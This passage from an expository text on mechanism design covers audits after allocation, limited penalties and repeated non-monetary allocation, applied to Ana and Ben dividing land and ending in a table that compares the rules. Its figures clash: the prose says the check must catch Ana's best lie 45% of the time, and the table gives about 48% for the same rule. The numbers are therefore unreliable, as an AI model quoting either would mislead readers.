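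A mediator who checks before the award can withhold the whole prize from a liar, but the penalty may be much smaller if the check comes afterward. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies this second case. Suppose a winner who has lied loses half the value of the prize. A claimant with a low value must then be at least half as likely to win by reporting honestly as by claiming a high value. Otherwise, the claimant would gain by lying.

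The mediator therefore can't favour high claims as much as it would like. With many claimants, the best rule puts everyone above a threshold on a shortlist, adds a fraction of those below it, and picks the winner at random. With few claimants, the highest claim wins, but the mediator limits how high or low claims can be.

A mediator may also have time for only a few checks. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (2024) finds that the best rule for several identical prizes is to award some on merit and the rest by lottery. Under this rule, honesty is a claimant's best choice on average over what the others might report, but not in every case.

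When claimants meet repeatedly, a mediator can penalize misreporting by reducing a claimant's future shares. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, consider a resource that goes to one claimant in each round. The mediator doesn't know in advance how much claimants tend to value the resource, and can audit a winner but can't take the resource back.

The rule keeps the total loss below a limit that depends on the number of claimants but not on the number of rounds. It also needs few audits, since the upper bound on their number only about doubles between a thousand rounds and a million. The result extends to audits with random errors and to audits that claimants can partly distort. The rule would suit teams that share a computer every day, but not Ana and Ben, who divide their land once.

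For a single division, the mediator can use adjusted winner with the milder penalty described earlier, and split each region equally if the check flags either claimant. An honest claimant gets at least 50 points even if the check misses every lie or flags claimants at random.

The same reasoning works for n claimants. Maximum Nash welfare gives each claimant at least 1/n of the total value according to their reported values, which are the true ones if the claimant is honest. If everyone gets an equal split whenever the check flags someone, an honest claimant always gets at least 1/n of what they consider the whole to be worth.

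To deter Ana's best lie, the check still has to catch it at least 45% of the time. If an audit had the 58% success rate of the best tool in AuditBench and no false alarms, the mediator would have to audit about 78% of reports like hers.

The mediator also can't rely on Ben to expose a lie, because once Ana has reported 41, Ben gets 50.4 points if nobody notices and 50 if the check catches her. The mediator therefore has to run the audits and commit to them before the reports come in.

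None of these rules detects a distorted delegate. But if Ben's delegate is faithful, adjusted winner still guarantees him 50 points against one.

The table compares the rules for Ana and Ben. The last column shows losses relative to the 63.6 points each would get from adjusted winner if both reported honestly. The last two rows assume that the check flags 5% of honest reports.

| Rule | What it needs from the check | What an honest claimant is guaranteed if the check fails | What is lost if the check works |
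|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of each region | Nothing | 50 points | 13.6 points each |
| Partial allocation | Nothing | At least half of the Nash share (42 points here) | 21.6 points each |
| Lottery between two divisions of the plots | Nothing | At least two-thirds of the maximin share | About 12 points each on average |
| Plant-and-Steal with 20 plots | Rankings that claimants can't influence | At least a tenth of the maximin share (Ana gets 38 points and Ben 44 if both rankings are backwards) | Ben loses 3.6 points and Ana gains 6.4 |
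| Adjusted winner, with claimants bound to keep what they win | Nothing, but it doesn't deter Ana | 50 points | Nothing if both are honest |
| Adjusted winner, with an equal split if the check flags anyone | Must catch Ana's best lie about 48% of the time | 50 points | 1.3 points each on average |
| Adjusted winner, with forfeiture for a flagged claimant | Must catch Ana's best lie about 19% of the time | Nothing, because the check may wrongly flag her | 3.2 points each on average |
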